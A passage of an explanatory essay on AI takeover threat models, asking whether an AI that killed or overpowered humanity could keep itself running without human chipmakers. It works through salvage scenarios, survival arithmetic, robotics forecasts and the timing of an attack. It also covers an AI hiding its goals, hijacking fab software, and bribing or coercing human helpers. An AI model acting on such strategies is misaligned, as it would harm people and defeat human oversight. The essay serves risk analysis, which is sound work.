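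If these premises are true, an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that keeps it running. China's slow progress on EUV machines, even with former ASML engineers, supports the last premise.

One objection is that the AI could work out chipmaking by itself. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but thinks the AI couldn't be sure until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, since most people couldn't run a fab.

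The AI could practice first, but people would probably notice. It is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or enslave the specialists until it had learned their skills, but it would need all of the relevant people, who are scattered across the world. That is harder than winning over a small group of its choosing.

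Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that people usually expect an AI to kill humans because it has long-term goals and wants resources to pursue them, so an AI without such goals would have less reason to attack. AI Impacts still takes murder-suicide seriously, because some people commit it.

The argument gives an AI with long-term plans a reason to wait. Readers of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone at once would surely have foreseen the problem and made itself independent first. One reader expected it to keep some people alive for generations because that would be the easiest way to become independent. Another worried about a weaker AI that seizes data centers and communications, does terrible damage, and later finds that nobody is left to repair it. The AI Impacts argument does not rule out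 that kind of mistake.

### Starting again from salvage

Another reader complained that AI Impacts had overstated the AI's difficulties by never imagining how an AI would try to solve them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, did imagine it, in a debate with a reader in the comments under a 2025 essay (Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a new, brain-like kind of AI could appear suddenly and need very little computing). Byrnes asked the reader to suppose that everyone on Earth died at once and left behind one small AI system:

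1. An AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on a single chip. A solar panel powers it, and it controls two simple robots.
2. The robots collect chips and solar panels from houses and data centers. Each chip they get running hosts another copy of the AI.
3. The robots repair one another and build more robots from salvaged parts.
4. The growing workforce slowly learns to make chips.

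Going from two robots to 10,000 takes a little over 12 doublings. If each doubling took three months, the AI would have its 10,000 robots in about three years.

Byrnes thinks the equipment would last long enough. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades. An AI that couldn't replace its chips would take better care of them than data centers do, by keeping them clean and cool. Students have also built a robot for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

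The AI also wouldn't need to copy TSMC, because companies built today's supply chain to make chips cheaply, and a simpler one might do if cost didn't matter. Byrnes's example is electron-beam lithography, which mask shops already use. It can draw finer patterns than EUV light, and the machines are far easier to build, but they are much too slow for a commercial fab. An AI with no competitors could make up for the low speed by filling square kilometers of warehouses with them.

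The reader objected that the power grid would collapse within days and generators would break within weeks or months. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel in the story for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The reader then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chain, though painfully and slowly. The reader had earlier estimated that this would take 300 to 3,000 years or more, because easily accessible resources would be scarce and the AI would have little computing power.

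The concession applies only to an AI that already has a chip, a power source and a robot working together when the grid fails. Byrnes expects many such setups to exist by then. If none existed, the AI would stop when the data centers did.

The AI might also act before it was ready, because people might shut it down or build a rival AI with different goals while it waited. It could attack without a working fab if it was confident enough that it could build one later. AI Impacts regards this as an unacceptable gamble, but an AI that expected people to shut it down soon might think waiting was the bigger risk.

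### How much computing one AI worker needs

Byrnes's scenario works only if the AI is small. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top consumer GPU, could run an AI with von Neumann's abilities at human speed. The estimate assumes developers have already spent a few years making the AI more efficient.

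Byrnes bases the estimate on the brain, where between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals cross the synapses (the connections between nerve cells) every second. Allowing one arithmetic operation per signal gives at most 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a tenth of what an H100 achieves in training. Byrnes thinks the true requirement is far lower because a program wouldn't have to imitate nerve cells, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator.

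Others expect the AI to need much more. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second five years after the first one appeared. That is about 300 H100s. Memory might also be a problem. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and if an AI had to store one byte for each, it would fill the memory of more than 1,000 H100s. Byrnes answers that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits, or 12 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming GPU.

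Nobody has built an AI that can keep itself running without human chipmakers, so the evidence is indirect. Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to become one, so measuring how many chips they need wouldn't settle the question.

Byrnes concedes that the salvage scenario would fail if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs. Rooftop solar panels and some batteries could power one gaming GPU, but 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so each robot would need its own small power plant.

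### A survival calculation

The AI survives if its chips last until it can make new ones. Suppose chips fail at a steady rate, and the rebuilding needs some minimum number of AI workers. Then:

*years until too few workers remain = L × ln(chips / (chips per worker × workers needed))*

Here *L* is the average life of a chip in years, and *ln* is the natural logarithm. The starting stock is the world's 20.2 million AI chips, each treated as an H100, and the figure of 10,000 workers for the rebuilding is only a guess. AI Impacts's figure for chip lifetime gives an *L* of about 6, and Byrnes's "decades" could mean 30.

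| Chips per AI worker | Workers at the start | Years left if chips last 6 years | Years left if chips last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Byrnes) | 20.2 million | 46 | 228 |
| 300 (Metaculus) | 67,000 | 11 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | Too few workers from the start | Too few workers from the start |

If the AI also needs 20 years to build a useful fab, it survives with either chip lifetime at one chip per worker and fails with either at 10,000 chips per worker. ASML's EUV machines took about that long to develop, though a crude fab should be easier.

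Chip lifetime decides the outcome only in the middle row, where the AI could improve its chances by keeping spare chips switched off. With 300 chips per worker and the shorter lifetime, it would run three million chips and lose half a million a year. If unused chips didn't deteriorate, the other 17 million could replace those losses for about 34 years.

Computing per worker is the assumption that matters most, because the table's estimates of it differ by a factor of 10,000, while the estimates of chip lifetime differ by a factor of five. The number of workers matters in the same way, because the formula multiplies it by computing per worker. If the rebuilding took a million workers, an AI that used one chip per worker, with chips that lasted six years, would keep running for 18 years and narrowly miss the deadline.

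Byrnes counts on hundreds of millions of GPUs in homes and data centers. With ten times as many chips, an AI that needed 10,000 per worker could get started, but it would run for only four years if the chips lasted six years, or 21 years if they lasted 30.

The fab must also replace chips as they fail. Suppose its crude chips do a hundredth of the work of an H100, a wafer yields 50 of them, and they last six years. To supply 10,000 workers with the equivalent of one H100 each, the fab would need to process about 280 wafers a month. At 300 H100s each, it would need about 83,000 a month, more than the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for China's SMIC in 2026. A crude fab could therefore sustain a small, efficient AI, but an AI that needs hundreds of H100s per worker would have to rebuild something close to a modern chip industry.

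### Robots in fabs and data centers

The calculation assumes capable robots. The journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR disagreed about this assumption in 2026 while debating when AI would become self-sufficient (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every person suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips, build data centers and keep the power on. Byrnes's scenario requires less, because the AI only has to last until it has learned to do these things.

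| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10 to 20% never |
| Main weakness of robots | Probably their "brains" | Hands, durability and repair costs |
| Unwritten knowledge in fabs | AI could train on it or relearn it by trial and error | Restarting fabs without their staff could take decades |
| Evidence that would change the forecast | No progress in general-purpose robotics | Rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots |

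Lee's view comes from reporting on robots that worked well and then spread slowly. Around 2020 he visited Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunch. The robots seemed ready to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says more generally that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting it to work for a few dozen customers. Lee also doubts that companies will buy many humanoid robots, because a fixed robot with a person handing it parts is usually cheaper. That arrangement could automate 99% of a job and still leave AI dependent on people for the last 1%.

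Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks robot hardware is already good enough (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. The machines lacked a cheap controller that could see and think. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch, so an AI might not need perfect hands. Engineers could also mount tools directly on a robot's arm.

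Robots are getting closer to being able to do the work of human chipmakers. In August 2026, Binder wrote that AI systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models could run robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, though Lee would ask how long its motors would last.

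People are probably easier to replace in data centers than in fabs. Much of the physical work in a data center is swapping failed parts, and cableless compute trays like Nvidia's should make that easier for a robot. In a fab, the work left to people is mostly maintenance and repairs. These jobs require a delicate touch and the unwritten knowledge that Lee worries about, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

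Cotra has a good answer on the engineers' knowledge, because companies have a strong reason to collect it. A chipmaker that trained AI on its engineers' repairs could open fabs where experienced staff are scarce. But the training would have to happen while the engineers were still there, so it would help an AI only if it waited instead of attacking early.

### How human leverage could shrink first

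AI Impacts expects people to notice if an AI practices making chips, but the AI may not need to practice in secret, because companies are automating chip production. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate it as soon as AI can handle the work. Each step they automated would test whether that part of the supply chain can run without people, and investors would welcome the automation.

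Forethought, a research group, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. Each would weaken the position of human chipmakers in a different way.

**Software.** AI finds better methods for training and running AI. This needs no new chips, so it could be the fastest of the three. It would also reduce the number of chips each AI worker needs, which matters most in the survival calculation. If the computing needed per worker fell threefold a year, as the computing needed to train a model to a given level reportedly does, 10,000 chips per worker would become 300 in about three years and one in a little over eight. People could lose most of their leverage this way before any robots worked in fabs.

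**Chip technology.** In this loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them, as design agents have begun to do. Each chip then does more work, but people still run the fabs. This loop is slower because engineers have to manufacture a new design before anyone can use it.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. This is the only loop that directly replaces the people the AI Impacts argument depends on. It is probably the slowest to start, because someone first has to build the robots and the factories.

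The third loop could still become fast. Binder calculated that a fully automated economy that put its output into building more of itself could double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The calculation used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. Starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

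These figures are much higher than the 20 to 30% faster growth that a Samsung engineer expected from AI doing only office work, mainly because Binder assumes that AI also does the physical work. But Binder's data cover whole industries, so they can't show a bottleneck at a single company such as ASML or Zeiss. Growth in leading chips would probably be slower at first than the average suggests.

People may not notice when AI stops depending on their work. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides automation into three stages. At "adequacy", machines could just about keep an industry going if all the people left. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Nobody would hand an industry over to barely adequate machines, so nobody would notice the first stage. By the time companies found it profitable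 to dismiss their staff, AI might for years have been able to keep itself running without them.

### Does narrow AI in fabs help a takeover?

An older argument is that even narrow machine learning in chipmaking makes a takeover by AI easier. An AI seeking more computing power could more easily seize a step that software already controls than one that depends on people's judgment. It might hijack the narrow models, much as the computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, took control of equipment in Iran's nuclear program. Factory staff might also understand the process less well once a model ran it, and so notice interference more slowly.

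The opposing view is that laying out a chip or sorting defects is a specialized task, and that a program that does it well brings general AI no closer to running a fab. Whether this is right depends largely on how easily one AI can take over a job from another. This is probably easy in chip design, where agents work through standard software that any capable model could learn to use. It looks harder inside a fab, because a model trained on one machine often works poorly on another.

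Breaking a fab is also much easier than running one. An AI that hacked a fab today could stop production, as a virus did at TSMC in 2018, but it couldn't keep the fab running unless it could also do the repairs. The threat of stopping production might still give the AI leverage, because people depend on chips too.

### How many people AI still needs

An AI could also take control while people kept working for it. Byrnes thinks a very capable AI could steal or earn money, hack computers, and hire, bribe or threaten people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. He points out that Joseph Stalin gained control of a country without superhuman abilities. The reader who debated him replied that Stalin needed years and many allies, and took over an existing state and industrial base. But an AI would also have the existing economy if it took control without destroying it. The need for human chipmakers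 is therefore a better protection against extinction than against takeover.

How much protection AI's reliance on people offers depends on how many people it needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Lee agrees that the number is very large, partly because the work is spread across many places. If a mine in Chile supplies a material, for example, someone has to be at that mine.

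Lee and Cotra both think the number of people an AI would need could fall long before it reaches zero. Lee expects that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could in principle run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks the risk rises sharply once the number falls to thousands, because an AI could find or coerce that many helpers much more easily than it could control tens of millions of people in many countries.

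Nobody has measured how many of the people in the chain behind AI, from power plants to TSMC's fabs, AI could do without. Cotra wants researchers to map that chain and make this count every year. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, almost no one has publicly worked out how quickly large numbers of AIs could build the technologies that people speculate about. Its one example of such work is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labor could build.
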